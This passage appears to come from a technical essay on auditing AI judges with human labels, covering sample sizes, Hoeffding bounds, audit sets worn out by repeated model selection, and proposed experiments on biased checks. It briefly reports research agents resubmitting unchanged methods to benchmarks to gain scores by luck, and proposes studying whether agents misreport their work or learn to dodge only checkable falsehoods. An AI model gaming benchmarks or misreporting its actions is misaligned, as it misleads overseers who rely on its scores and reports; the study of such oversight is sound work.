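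An audit is worthwhile only if it needs fewer labels than the training it replaces. It needs too many in the example of the single average, where even someone who knew the verifier's centre would need about 400 more real measurements to tell whether it lay within 0.10σ of the truth. Adding those measurements to the first 100 would cut the error to 0.002σ² without a verifier. An audit of a language model's judge can need far fewer labels than training, because the judge may label millions of answers of many kinds while the audit only estimates how often it is right. However, the judge could be right overall but often wrong on one subject. If 2 per cent of the comparisons concern medicine, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, which is too few to estimate the judge's accuracy on medicine reliably.

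Human labels also limit what an audit can find. If a wrong answer convinces both the judge and the person, the audit counts it as agreement.

### Why an audit set wears out

The margins above hold only if nobody has used the labels to make decisions. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a judge that each truly agree with people 90 per cent of the time, tests them on the same 400 labels and keeps the best. If their random errors are independent, the winner will score nearly 93 per cent on average, although it is no better than the rest. The effect would be smaller if the versions shared many errors. The research agents that resubmitted unchanged methods to Chen and colleagues' benchmarks were trying to get a higher score through the same kind of luck.

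Repeated selection makes this worse, because each choice favours models that happen to do well on those particular 400 comparisons, and the next round builds on that choice. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound, 400 labels guarantee a margin of error of 6.8 points with 95 per cent confidence for one judge fixed in advance. If a developer has picked the best of 20 candidates in each of ten rounds, the guarantee must cover 20¹⁰ possible final judges, and the margin grows to about 20 points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the audit can no longer establish that.

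Labels used to choose between models become part of the training signal. They are still useful for choosing, but they no longer give an outside measure of the result. A developer can fix this by keeping two sets, one for choosing a model and another for measuring the chosen one, and replacing the second set after each use. At Lambert's price, 400 new labels a round cost at least $400, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

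### How much outside signal is enough

How much outside checking is enough probably depends on how biased the check is, how often the training loop uses it and how good the starting model is. Researchers could vary these separately on programming tasks, where a very large hidden test suite can stand in for the truth. Training would use a weakened version of this check. One version would reverse some verdicts at random. Another would produce the same number of wrong verdicts by leaving out every test of one kind, such as tests with empty inputs. The full suite would also check 0, 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the programs in each round. Some runs would start from a weak model and others from a strong one, and all would last at least ten rounds.

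If the regression results carry over, random errors should mainly slow the loop down, while missing tests should limit accuracy. The same faulty check should then improve the weak model and harm the strong one. The most useful result would be the smallest share of full checks that removes this limit. If 1 per cent is enough at both round ten and round 30, a small outside signal can correct a persistent bias. If the required share keeps growing as the model improves, an audit budget set at the start will eventually be too small to correct the bias.

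A similar experiment could test one part of honesty, whether agents accurately report what they have done. Agents would carry out long tasks and write reports, a model would judge the reports, and researchers would compare a small random share with the logs. The other logs would stay hidden until the end, when the researchers would use them to find out whether checking a few reports had made all the reports more accurate, or had only taught the agents to avoid the kinds of false statement that the checks could catch.
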